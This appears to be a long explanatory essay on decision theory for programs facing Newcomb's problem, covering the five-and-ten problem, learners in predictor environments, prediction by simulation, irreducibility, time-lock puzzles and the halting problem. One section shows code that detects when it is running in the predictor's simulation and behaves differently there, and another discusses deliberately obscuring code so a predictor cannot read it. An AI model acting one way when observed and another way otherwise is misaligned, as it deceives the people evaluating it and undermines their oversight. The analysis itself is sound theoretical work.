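EDT runs into trouble when the chooser knows exactly what the code does. Any output the program won't produce then has probability zero, and standard probability theory does not define probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein point out that adding a little randomness doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a program will take the better option only if a cosmic ray hits its hardware. If it takes that option, its hardware has been damaged and it will have to pay a large sum for repairs, so EDT may rate the better option as worse.

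The program could try to avoid probabilities by looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I output this, I get that much" and then choosing the output with the highest payoff. But in logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, whatever the second part says.

The standard illustration is the five-and-ten problem. A program may take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it knows its own code and the rules. It goes through a list of statements about what each output would pay. When it finds a proof of one, it takes the note to which that statement assigns the higher payoff. Suppose that the first statement on the list, S, is this:

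S: if I output "five" I get $5, and if I output "ten" I get $0.

To keep the example short, let the program take the $10 note if there is no proof of S. (It needs an unlimited ability to find proofs, so this is an idealisation.) One would expect it to find no proof and take the $10. In fact it takes the $5:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The program then outputs "five" and gets $5.
2. The first half of S is therefore true. The second half is true as well, because the program does not output "ten".
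3. So if S has a proof, S is true. This reasoning uses only the program's code and the rules, so the program's axioms are enough to prove it.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that if suitable axioms prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", they also prove S.
5. So there is a proof of S. The program finds it and takes the $5.

The program makes no logical error. S is true only because the program never takes the $10, so S is useless for predicting what taking the $10 would pay.

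Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that avoids this trap by considering outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it looks for a policy that provably leads to it, and it stops when it finds one. In the five-and-ten problem, it first looks for a policy that provably yields $10. If it proved that "five" yields $10, it would output "five" and get $5, making the proven statement false. Sound axioms don't prove false statements, so it finds no such proof. It does find a proof that "ten" yields $10, so it takes the $10.

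This works because the algorithm is evaluating its own output, but it can fail when the algorithm evaluates other code. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, the policies High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and the code always outputs Low. The axioms prove that this code doesn't output Med, so they also prove "if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3". An algorithm that tries Med before High will then report Med as the best policy. Similarly, if a program always takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, it can be proved both that it would get $1,000,000 if it took one box and that it would get nothing if it took one box. Soares and Fallenstein ask how complicated code has to be before it makes sense to ask what it should do, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify.

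FDT's graph avoids these proofs, but whoever draws it must decide which other computations would change if the program's output were different. Soares and Fallenstein say that nobody has a satisfactory general method for deciding this. For example, the graph has to show whether a different output from the small program that multiplied the contents of the transparent box by 100 would mean a different output from the shorter program, which had the same policy but skipped the multiplication. It also has to show whether Omega's prediction would change, even if Omega only skimmed the code and made a good guess.

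This makes FDT incomplete, but it does little to weaken its advice in Newcomb's problem, where we are told that Omega worked out the output from the code. CDT also needs someone to draw a graph. It treats the program's act as a single point that one can change while leaving everything else alone, although a great many transistors produce that act. Soares and Fallenstein think CDT's graph is easier to construct than FDT's.

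### Two games in one problem

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that no theory of such suppositions is necessary, because the problem runs together two different games. Let y be the choice and g be Omega's prediction. There are two ways to write their joint probability:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

A player called Fearful uses the first equation, in which the chooser sets P(y), the probability of each choice, and Omega sets P(g | y), the probability of each prediction given the choice. If Omega is perfect, g always equals y, so the chooser does best by taking one box with probability 1, which earns $1,000,000.

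Realist, the other player, uses the second equation. Omega sets P(g), and the chooser can choose any distribution h(y). P(y | g) equals h(y) for every g, so the choice is independent of the prediction. Two-boxing therefore earns $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever P(g) is.

Wolpert and Benford show that one can't play both games at once. Suppose Omega is right with probability R, whichever choice the chooser makes, and R is above one half. Let t be the probability of two-boxing and s = 1 − t the probability of one-boxing. If the choice is independent of the prediction, the odds of two-boxing must be the same after either prediction:

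R × t / ((1 − R) × s) = (1 − R) × t / (R × s)

If s and t are both above zero, the choice is independent of the prediction only if R² = (1 − R)², so R must be exactly one half. For example, if R is 0.9 and the chooser takes one box half the time, it one-boxes in 90% of the cases where Omega predicted one-boxing and in 10% of the others, so its choice is not independent of the prediction. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's problem isn't properly posed until someone says which game is being played, and that Omega's exact accuracy is irrelevant.

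Neal replies that Realist's game leaves out Omega's skill at predicting, which defines the problem. Two-boxers can accept that skill. They can agree that the prediction and the choice are correlated, deny that the choice affects the prediction, and calculate with the unconditional probability of a full box, as Lewis's formula requires. This seems right, and it means that Wolpert and Benford haven't dissolved the disagreement between CDT and EDT.

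Their proof also has an exception when s or t is zero, which is always the case for a program without random bits. The choice is then trivially independent of the prediction, and Omega can still have any level of accuracy. Wolpert and Benford still find a conflict when Omega is perfectly accurate, because choosing h would then fix P(g), which Realist assumed that Omega sets independently. But FDT and CDT disagree about whether the running program should reason as if its output fixed the prediction.

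### Programs that learn which box to take

Many programs choose by trying actions, recording the rewards and repeating the actions that brought high rewards, without applying a decision theory. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, a 2021 conference paper by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies what happens to such learners when the environment responds to their policy. In its model, rewards and changes of state may depend on the learner's probability of taking each action as well as on the action it takes. In the paper's example, drivers who know that a certain type of driverless car is always cautious will cut in front of it.

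Their version of Newcomb's problem has smaller prizes. Let p be the probability with which the learner's policy one-boxes. Omega knows p and predicts one-boxing with the same probability. The opaque box then holds 10, and otherwise it is empty. The transparent box holds 5. So

expected reward of one-boxing = 10p

expected reward of two-boxing = 10p + 5

expected reward of the whole policy = p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

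The best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10. But a learner that estimates the reward for each action separately finds that two-boxing earns 5 more, however often it one-boxes. It therefore two-boxes more often, which lowers both estimates. If it converges, it converges to two-boxing every time, which earns 5.

Bell and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for learners whose reward estimates become accurate and which eventually choose the action with the highest estimate almost always. If such a learner's policy converges, it converges to one that is "strongly ratifiable", meaning that no available action has a higher expected reward, given that policy, than the actions the policy takes. Two-boxing is the only such policy in their version of Newcomb's problem. A learner that stops trying two-boxing after a few attempts may never get an accurate estimate of it, so the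 theorem doesn't rule out that it settles on one-boxing.

A strongly ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to changes in policy, but a learner may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, a person chooses between two cities, and Death goes to the one he predicts the person will choose. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner takes the action with the highest estimated reward except for occasional experiments, so it never mixes evenly and its policy never converges. Other learners give each action a probability that rises with its estimated reward. In simulations of a version with unequal rewards, these usually found the best mixture, provided that they shifted towards the highest-estimated action slowly enough. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which even this second type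 almost surely fails to converge.

The learner ends up with half of what it could have received, so none of this shows that two-boxing is rational. The result also depends on Omega knowing the policy's probabilities but not which action the learner will draw from them. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of the problem Omega predicts the action itself, and that this makes it an ordinary learning problem. If Omega predicts the action perfectly, one-boxing always yields 10 and two-boxing always yields 5, even when the learner is only experimenting, so the same learner would come to prefer one-boxing.

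An alternative is to give the program estimates for whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does this. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decisions under uncertainty in which an agent can keep a set of hypotheses without assigning a probability to every one, and judge each policy by its expected reward under the hypothesis that is worst for that policy. The agent goes through a grid of candidate policies, chooses the one with the highest worst-case expected reward, draws an action from it, and updates its hypotheses on what it observes.

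The agent's pessimism can help it avoid catastrophes, but it can also reduce its reward when the danger is rare. In one test without a predictor, the agent chose repeatedly between two gambles, and in "risky" worlds the better-looking gamble occasionally lost 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the agent had a catastrophe rate of 4%, compared with 65% for an ordinary Bayesian agent that started with only a 1% probability of being in a risky world. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the pessimistic agent's median regret (the reward it missed compared with the best policy) was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that started with the correct probability.

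In the Newcomb test, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. For a policy that one-boxes with probability p, an Omega of accuracy R predicted one-boxing with probability

p × (2R − 1) + (1 − R)

If the program one-boxes with probability p and the predictor is right with probability R, the opaque box is full with probability pR + (1 − p)(1 − R). The policy's expected reward is ten times this probability, plus 1 − p for the transparent box. Raising p from 0 to 1 changes the expected reward by 20R − 11, so one-boxing is better when R is above 0.55, the same threshold that evidential decision theory (EDT) gives for prizes in this ratio. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the agent one-boxed when R was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below, and its average reward matched the best possible.

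Aryal and colleagues present this as a success for infra-Bayesian decision theory, but the worst-case rule doesn't seem to have contributed. They gave the agent the payoffs, Omega's accuracy and the prediction formula in advance, so it had nothing to learn. With a single known environment, the worst-case expected value equals the ordinary expected value. The agent one-boxed because it compared policies using a formula in which the prediction depends on the policy. An agent that assumed a fixed probability that the box was full would have taken both boxes, however accurate Omega was.

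## Predicting a program by running it, and what that costs

Omega's accuracy has so far been assumed. If the chooser is a program, Omega's most direct way to predict its choice is to simulate it by running a copy first and seeing what the copy does. For a program about to face the boxes, this takes six steps.

1. Copy the code and the program's state.
2. Reproduce every input that the program will receive before it chooses.
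3. Run the copy on those inputs, on a faster computer.
4. Read the copy's output.
5. Put the million in the opaque box if the output is "one box", and leave the box empty if it is "both boxes".
6. Let the real program start.

The first step is easy, since digital computers allow exact copying. Neal suggests that a predictor whose simulation of a person runs too slowly could slow down time for that person with a strong gravitational field, an idea he calls utterly impractical. If the chooser is a program, Omega can simply pause it. Omega may not need a second computer either, since it can save the program's state, run the program to its output, restore the saved state and start again. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) lists running several copies of an AI and erasing its memory among the things that become possible when a player is a program.

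### Matching the copy's surroundings

The second step can be much harder. If the program receives only a description of the two boxes, Omega gives the copy the same description. But a program with a clock, a temperature sensor or a network connection can base its choice on any of them. In Neal's example, a person's decision may depend on whether a pencil lead breaks during a calculation. A program's decision might depend on whether a message arrives a millisecond late.

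Suppose Omega runs the copy on a computer a thousand times as fast as the original's, and the copy can read a real clock. If the program counts its own steps between two readings, the copy's count will be a thousand times too high. Omega therefore has to give the copy a false clock that advances with the copy's steps.

An author who knows that Omega will run a copy can exploit any difference that remains:

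```
if the surroundings look like Omega's laboratory:
    return "one box"
else:
    return "both boxes"
```

The copy outputs "one box", so Omega fills the opaque box. The real program then takes both boxes and its author collects $1,001,000. A missing network or a sensor reading that never fluctuates would be enough for the copy to detect that it is in the laboratory. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other, and they assume that the simulated AI either does not learn of the simulation or cannot react to it. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* likewise assumes that an AI cannot tell a sufficiently good simulation from reality. Without such an assumption, Omega cannot rely on a simulation to predict the program above.

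Omega can predict more accurately if it reads the code as well as running it. Suppose the program takes both boxes only after receiving the payout date, digitally signed by a time service. Omega can't forge the signature, but it can find the check in the code and edit the copy it runs so that the check passes.

This no longer works if the program needs the missing input to compute its choice. The program's author could encrypt the instruction that makes the choice and arrange for the key to arrive on payout day. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes a service that would do this. A trusted agent publishes a new secret at regular intervals, say every hour, and on request encrypts data under a secret it has not yet published. The author fixes the hidden instruction at submission and can't edit it later, but Omega can't run it until the agent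 publishes the secret. Omega also can't easily check an author's promise that the instruction is to take one box, because the scheme gives observers no way to verify what somebody has encrypted.

### How long the prediction takes

Now suppose that Omega can reproduce all the inputs. Let t be the number of steps the program takes before it gives its output, and v the number of steps that Omega's computer carries out per second. Let k be the overhead, the number of steps that Omega's computer spends on each step of the program. If Omega has D seconds before it must fill the box, simulation works when

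k × t / v ≤ D

If both computers have the same kind of processor, the copy runs directly and k is close to 1. The overhead is larger if Omega has a single machine that must be able to imitate every other. Theorists study this case with Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes according to a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of it. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) reports that a universal machine with several tapes can imitate a run of t steps in about t × log t steps, times a constant. This goes back to a 1966 result by Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns.

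Take a program of 10^15 steps. On a computer that carries out 10^9 steps per second it runs for a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Let Omega's computer carry out 10^12 steps per second. (A single processor core today manages a few billion, so this Omega owns a machine that nobody can buy.) The logarithm of 10^15 to base 2 is about 50. Leaving the constant aside:

| Omega's method | Steps | Time |
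|---|---|---|
| direct copy, k = 1 | 10^15 | about 17 minutes |
| universal machine, k = 50 | 5 × 10^16 | about 14 hours |

Omega can use either method if it has a day, but it needs the direct copy if it has only an hour. The machine's design also matters, because a machine with one tape may need as many as t² steps to do what a machine with several tapes does in t steps. Here that would be 10^30 steps, which would take Omega more than 30 billion years.

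If Omega must fill the box before the program starts, its time limit D is the time between the program's submission and its start. If Omega may wait until just before the program gives its output, D also includes the program's running time. In that case, Omega finishes first whenever v / k is higher than the speed of the program's computer, however many steps the author adds.

### Programs without a shortcut

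Omega may not need to carry out all 10^15 steps. It can skip most of them for some programs but not for others, and cellular automata provide simple examples of both kinds.

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white, with a rule for computing the next row. The new colour of a cell depends only on its own old colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight different colourings, and the rule assigns a colour to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 such rules, which researchers refer to by number. A chooser might work like this:

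```
start with a single black cell
apply the rule 32 million times
if the middle cell of the last row is black:
    return "one box"
else:
    return "both boxes"
```

The pattern can grow by one cell on each side with every row, so computing n rows takes about n² cell updates. For 32 million rows that is about 10^15 updates, as many steps as in the example above if each update counts as one step.

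With rule 158, Omega can skip nearly all of this work, because Zwirn and Delahaye give the pattern of row n directly. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the row is 111 followed by repetitions of 0011 if n is odd, and repetitions of 1110 followed by a 1 if n is even. The middle cell is therefore white when n leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 4, and black otherwise. Since 32 million is divisible by 4, the middle cell is black and the program one-boxes.

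Zwirn and Delahaye see no comparable formula for rule 30 or rule 110. Stephen Wolfram, who studied these automata extensively, conjectured that for most processes, the only way to find the state after n steps is to go through all n steps. He calls such processes computationally irreducible.

Zwirn and Delahaye think this definition is too strict if taken literally. A program might compute a series of rows that all differ slightly from the automaton's rows, and correct only the last one. It would never reproduce the automaton's history, but it would hardly have found a shortcut either. In their definition, a process is irreducible if every program that computes its nth state for all n must pass through intermediate results from which the earlier states can be quickly recovered. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, distinguishes "strongly irreducible" functions,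 for which this holds at every n, from "irreducible" ones, for which it holds at infinitely many n. The weaker notion covers, for example, a function that is hard to compute at odd n but always 1 at even n. Zwirn proves that no program computes a strongly irreducible function faster than the best step-by-step program, except by a constant factor. For a merely irreducible function, the same limit applies at infinitely many n.

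These theorems assume that a process meets the definition, but they don't show that any particular process does. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) says that nobody has yet rigorously shown this for rule 110 or for Langton's ant, an automaton in which an "ant" walks over a grid and changes the colours of its squares. Zwirn suggests some functions that seem strongly irreducible but doesn't prove that they are.

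There is a proven limit on shortcuts that work for every program. The time hierarchy theorem shows, roughly, that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. For example, some problems are solvable in about n² × log² n steps but not in any constant multiple of n² steps. Zwirn and Delahaye use this to show that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a factor of about log² n. A greater speed-up would apply to every program the machine imitates, including programs for problems that the theorem proves cannot be solved that quickly. An Omega that accepts any code and reports its output is a universal machine, so it has no general method that is much faster than running the code.

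### Why Omega may still predict such a program

A faster computer can still predict a program that has no shortcut. Irreducibility limits how many steps Omega can skip, not how fast it runs the rest. The formal results ignore constant factors by design. Zwirn and Delahaye cite a theorem that for any Turing machine, there is another that does the same work in as small a fraction of the steps as we like, plus the time needed to read the input. In the example of 10^15 steps, a constant factor of a thousand was the difference between 17 minutes and eleven and a half days.

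Faster hardware has limits. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, discusses whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can always settle this by checking all 2^n strings of symbols, but for n = 1,000 the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the computer finished. A program that one-boxes if it finds such a proof by this method is predictable in principle, but the program wouldn't finish in time to win its author any money either.

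The theorems also say nothing about one fixed program on one fixed input. The answer Omega needs is then either "one box" or "both boxes", and one of these two programs gives it immediately:

```
return "one box"
```

```
return "both boxes"
```

Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the fastest program for any finite result is one that prints the result. Omega may need a long calculation to know which of the two programs is right. But it may have already done that calculation for another author, or notice something special about this case. The theorems rule out a single fast method that works for every n, but the author has submitted only one value of n.

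Finally, a program may do a great deal of work that has no effect on its choice:

```
compute digits of pi for one year
return "one box"
```

Omega can read the last line and fill the box. It has to know that the work will end, which no general method can establish for every program, but this code sets a limit of one year. A less obvious case is a program that runs an automaton and bases its choice on some large-scale feature of the result. Zwirn mentions work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who showed that some automata that look irreducible have large-scale properties that can be predicted by ignoring the small details. This doesn't seem to work for some others, such as rule 30. A choice between two options contains very little information, so Omega may be able to predict it without predicting much else about the run.

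### A choice behind a time-lock puzzle

An author who wants to delay Omega therefore needs a problem whose answer nobody has on file, and the choice must depend on that answer. The work should also be hard to split among many computers. Rivest and colleagues designed time-lock puzzles for this purpose. They wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a computer had worked on it for a set time. Encrypting it with a short key and throwing the key away doesn't achieve this, because a thousand computers can search for the key a thousand times as fast as one, and a search may find the key early by luck.

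Their puzzle uses repeated squaring instead. The maker multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes the product n. The maker also publishes a starting number a and the number of squarings, t. To solve the puzzle, one squares a, divides by n and keeps the remainder, then does the same with the remainder, t times in all. The result is

b = a^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Rivest and colleagues use b to hide an encryption key, but a chooser can use it directly:

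```
x = a
repeat t times:
    x = remainder of x * x after division by n
if x is even:
    return "one box"
else:
    return "both boxes"
```

If p = 7, q = 11, a = 2 and t = 10, then n = 77 and the successive values of x are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The last value is even, so the program one-boxes.

Anyone who knows p and q can get this answer much faster. They compute (p − 1) × (q − 1) = 60, then divide 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4. Then b = 2^4 = 16, the same result without the ten squarings. The values soon repeat in this small example, which gives everyone a shortcut, but Rivest and colleagues expect that to be no help with large random primes. In a full-sized puzzle, the author can find the answer in a moment, while the program may need weeks. The author can try different values of a until the program makes the desired choice, then submit the code without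 p and q.

The difficulty for Omega depends on several assumptions. Factoring n must be hard, because finding (p − 1) × (q − 1) from n is as hard as finding p and q. Aaronson notes that the fastest known method for factoring a d-digit number takes about 2^(d^(1/3)) steps, but that the difficulty of factoring is a conjecture. There must also be no good way to split the squarings among many computers. Rivest and colleagues say only that they know of no obvious way, since each squaring needs the result of the one before.

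The puzzle also assumes that Omega's fastest single computer is not much faster than the program's. Rivest and colleagues thought this reasonable in 1996, when they estimated that large intelligence agencies had hardware only a small constant factor faster than consumer hardware. But if Omega's computer were a thousand times as fast as the program's, it would solve a one-year puzzle in less than nine hours.

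Once Omega has filled the box, the author can supply p and q as an input to the real run. The program then uses the shortcut and finishes almost at once, without the squarings that Omega had to do. The factors don't change the answer, so the choice is still the one that the author fixed at submission.

### What to submit to an Omega with a limited budget

Suppose that Omega predicts without error any program that it can afford to run or work out, and that everyone knows its budget. It needs a default rule for the programs that are left over. Let f be the probability that such an unread program gets a full box, and let C be what it costs the author, in dollars, to make a program unreadable and run it. A two-boxer that Omega can't read has an expected payoff, before costs, of

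f × 1,001,000 + (1 − f) × 1,000 = 1,000,000 × f + 1,000

The author's options are then:

| Program submitted | Expected result |
|---|---|
| readable one-boxer | 1,000,000 |
| readable two-boxer | 1,000 |
| unreadable one-boxer | 1,000,000 × f − C |
| unreadable two-boxer | 1,000,000 × f + 1,000 − C |

The unreadable two-boxer is better than the readable one-boxer when

1,000,000 × f + 1,000 − C > 1,000,000

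which means f > 0.999 + C / 1,000,000. Even if unreadability costs nothing, an unread program must therefore get a full box more than 999 times in a thousand. The threshold is so high because the author is risking a million dollars for an extra thousand. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, f would have to exceed just 0.9.

The cost of the computation, C, raises the threshold for f a little. The program of 10^15 steps ran for about 278 hours and cost $14 at an assumed price of five cents an hour, so f must be above 0.999014. Once C reaches $1,000, the unreadable two-boxer can't do better than a one-boxer even if the box is certain to be full. An author who uses a time-lock puzzle and supplies the factors afterwards avoids most of this expense.

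If Omega leaves the box empty for unread programs, f is 0 and the author should submit a one-boxer that is as easy to read as possible. A program that also does other complicated things should deal with Newcomb's problem in its first few lines, or come with a short proof that it takes one box. Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it, as Aaronson illustrates with factoring. The author could attach p and q to a time-locked one-boxer. Omega would multiply them to confirm they are the right factors, then use the shortcut.

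If Omega fills the box for unread programs, f is 1, and the unreadable two-boxer earns $1,000 − C more than the readable one-boxer. Authors should therefore submit the two-boxer whenever C is below $1,000. Omega's prediction is wrong each time an author does this, so Omega could keep its high accuracy under this rule only if few authors did.

Omega could instead guess from past cases, as Neal's predictor does when it sorts people into categories. Suppose it puts all the programs it hasn't read into one category and predicts that each will do what most earlier ones did. This resembles Neal's "impersonal Newcomb problem", in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone, based on whether most potential participants would take one box. Everyone then finds the same thing in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and one-boxers can no longer claim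 that their way of choosing makes people richer.

With this rule, CDT and EDT can differ even on what an author should submit, because an unread program doesn't cause Omega's prediction about it. Under CDT, an author whose program will go unread should submit a two-boxer. If that author is typical, a one-boxer may be better under EDT, because the author's choice is then evidence of what the majority did. Under both theories, a readable one-boxer is still better unless the author is almost sure that unread programs get a full box.

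An author who has written a two-boxer has good reason to hide it, but hiding a one-boxer gains nothing and may lose the million. Some programs are hard to read for unrelated reasons, but those made obscure on purpose should mostly be two-boxers. An Omega that keeps records will notice this pattern and leave the box empty for such programs.

Omega may also save money by running only some of the programs it could afford to run. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who is deciding whether to trust a company's AI with her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses her savings and the company takes $150,000. She can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI first.

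In the equilibrium where Alice uses this option, she simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts the AI blindly, while the company makes the AI defect 7% of the time. At that rate, blind trust costs her an expected 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000, the same as the price of a simulation. If simulation became cheaper, the company would defect less, but Alice would not simulate more often. If it became too expensive, she would never use it.

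An author might face an Omega that runs each submission with probability s and fills the box for all the programs it doesn't run. A two-boxer then expects

s × 1,000 + (1 − s) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 × s

and a one-boxer gets $1,000,000. One-boxing is better when s is above 0.001, so slightly more than one random check in a thousand is enough, as long as authors can't tell which programs Omega will check. Unlike Alice, Omega has no stated payoffs in Newcomb's problem. If checking costs it something and it doesn't care about mistakes, it will be tempted to stop checking, and authors who expect that should submit two-boxers.

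Unlike its author, a running program that Omega hasn't read can no longer make itself readable. If Omega has applied a fixed default rule, the contents of the box don't depend on what the program's code returns. Under both FDT and CDT, the program should then take both boxes. But the program can't conclude that it has gone unread just because it takes a long time to run. If its rule is "take both boxes if Omega lacks the computing power to simulate me", Omega can read that rule, compare the program's length with its own computing limit, and leave the box empty without running the program.

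## Programs that never halt and programs that predict Omega

Omega can learn what a program chooses by running it only if the program eventually makes a choice. Some programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Some people therefore call Newcomb's problem incoherent, because a perfect Omega would have to do something computers provably can't.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

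The halting problem asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Suppose there were such a program, called `halts`. Someone could then use it inside another program:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        repeat forever
    else:
        stop
```

Here `halts(p, p)` returns whether program p stops when its input is its own code. When `contrary` runs on its own code, it runs forever if `halts` returns that it stops, and stops if `halts` returns that it runs forever. Since `halts` gets this case wrong, a `halts` that is always correct can't exist.

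Henry Rice generalised the result in the 1950s. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No program can correctly decide, for all programs, which ones have such a property. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem is an example. Take any program p and any input x, and write this chooser:

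```
run p on x
return "one box"
```

A chooser can be written to run a program p on an input x and then one-box. It one-boxes if p halts on x, and otherwise never makes a choice. An Omega that could determine, for every submitted program, whether it one-boxes could therefore solve the halting problem.

### Does Newcomb's problem assume that halting is decidable?

In the forum thread *Newcomb's Problem*, one commenter compares Omega, which predicts what an arbitrary agent does, with a program that solves the halting problem by deciding whether an arbitrary Turing machine stops. The commenter concludes that neither can exist. Another wonders whether Omega would have to be more powerful than any Turing machine.

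The comparison holds only if Omega must predict arbitrary programs. Turing's and Rice's theorems are about methods that work for every program, but Newcomb's problem has one chooser. No theorem prevents Omega from finding the right prediction for a single chooser that stops, and the same is true for programs that have no shortcut.

A time limit removes the difficulty for all choosers. If a program has to answer within a billion steps, Omega can run it for that many steps and see whether it answers. Every program that runs on a real computer has a limit like this.

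In the comments on the blog post for Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, Patrick Cruce proposed a way to exploit having no limit on running time. The chooser picks a program at random and takes one box if it halts, or both boxes if it doesn't. He argued that Omega either gets stuck on the random program and never makes the offer, or has solved the halting problem. The chooser could then infer from the offer that the random program halts.

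A commenter called Pengvado pointed out that Omega can fill the box without looking at the random program. The chooser can never carry out the second half of Cruce's plan, because running a program never shows that it will run forever. If the random program halts, the chooser takes one box, as Omega predicted. If it doesn't, the chooser waits forever and gets no money and never learns whether the program halts.

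Cruce's plan can be written as the two-line chooser above, with the random program as p. It may be undecidable whether the chooser ever makes a choice, but it is obvious which choice it would make. The program's author also gains nothing by making Omega wait, because a program that never halts never takes a box.

If every program is guaranteed to halt, but with no time limit, Omega can be right every time by running each program to the end, though it can't know beforehand how long that will take. Without the guarantee, Omega may wait forever for a program that never answers. It could instead use a method that always finishes, but any such method will be wrong about some program that halts. One such program runs Omega's method on its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts.

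### Transparent boxes

This diagonal program is easiest to understand if both boxes are transparent, because it can then read the prediction from the large box. Omega fills that box if it predicts that the program will take only that box. A program without random bits has four possible policies:

| On a full box | On an empty box | If Omega predicts one-boxing | If Omega predicts two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
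| one box | one box | right | wrong |
| both boxes | both boxes | wrong | right |
| one box | both boxes | right | right |
| both boxes | one box | wrong | wrong |

The policy in the third row makes either prediction come true. If Omega predicts one-boxing, the program sees a million dollars and takes only that box. If Omega predicts two-boxing, the program sees an empty box and takes both. Omega therefore has no basis for choosing between the two predictions.

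The fourth policy is the diagonal program, which makes every prediction false. Even if Omega knows exactly what the program does in each case, it has no correct prediction to make, because filling the box or leaving it empty changes what the program does.

Drescher's version with transparent boxes avoids both difficulties. His Omega works out only what the program would do if it saw the million, which has a definite answer under all four policies. The opaque box in the standard problem has a similar effect because it hides the prediction from the program.

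If Omega instead predicts the actual choice and never makes a false prediction, the author should submit a program that one-boxes whatever it sees. Omega then has to fill the box. With the policy in the third row, the author gets either $1,000,000 or $1,000, and Omega decides which. The diagonal program gets $1,001,000 if Omega fills the box and nothing if Omega leaves it empty. An Omega that fills the box only after correctly predicting one-boxing will leave it empty for this program.

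### Computing the prediction instead of seeing it

An opaque box doesn't hide the prediction from a program that can work it out:

```
prediction = result of running Omega's code on my own code and input
if prediction is "one box":
    return "both boxes"
else:
    return "one box"
```

To predict Omega, the program needs Omega's code and all the data Omega used, including the program's own code. Omega's calculation must also finish, and the program needs enough time to run all of it before answering. Newcomb's problem doesn't normally give the chooser any of this. One of Aaronson's commenters quotes the lecture as saying that a chooser with a copy of the predictor's computer would defeat the predictor, but that the chooser doesn't have one.

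Suppose Omega predicts by running a copy of the chooser. The copy runs Omega's code, that code runs another copy of the program, and so on. If the program finished in a steps and Omega in b steps, each run would include every step of the other plus at least one of its own. Then a would be greater than b and b greater than a, which is impossible for finite numbers, so neither run can finish.

*Breaking Newcomb's Problem with Non-Halting states* (Slimepriestess, 2022) describes an idealised agent, Marion, who reasons like the diagonal program. She takes both boxes if she predicts that the opaque box is full, and only the opaque box if she predicts that it is empty. Against an equally powerful predictor, her reasoning never ends. Slimepriestess therefore adds a rule that Marion takes only the opaque box if her reasoning doesn't halt.

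A commenter objected that Marion has no general way to tell an endless loop from a very long calculation, but added that she could set a time limit. She would then reason for a fixed number of steps, give up and take one box. An Omega with a little more time could run her program to the end and fill the box. She gets the million because she stops trying to predict Omega. Slimepriestess also suggests that some decision theory might reliably win $1,001,000, but an Omega that predicts correctly never pays that much.

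Suppose instead that the limit is on Omega, which runs each program for a billion steps and leaves the box empty if there is no answer by then. A diagonal program with more time than Omega can carry out this whole procedure, but that takes more than a billion steps, so Omega's copy runs out of time. The real program correctly works out that the box is empty. It then returns "one box", as its code requires, and its author gets nothing.

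### Predicting each other by proof

Two programs can predict each other without simulation if they look for proofs about each other's code. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and LaVictoire and colleagues, in a shorter paper on the same results, study this in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Earlier proposals used programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Such a program finishes quickly, but defects against a copy to which somebody has added a comment. Their own program, FairBot, is more flexible:

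```
if there is a proof that the other program cooperates with me:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If FairBot's axioms prove only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The outcome between two FairBots is less clear because each one's choice depends on the other's. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second one does.

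1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if B has a proof, A is true.
2. If "A and B" has a proof, then A and B each have one, so both are true.
3. The axioms are enough to prove step 2. By Löb's theorem, which also produced the trap in the five-and-ten problem, they therefore prove "A and B".
4. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

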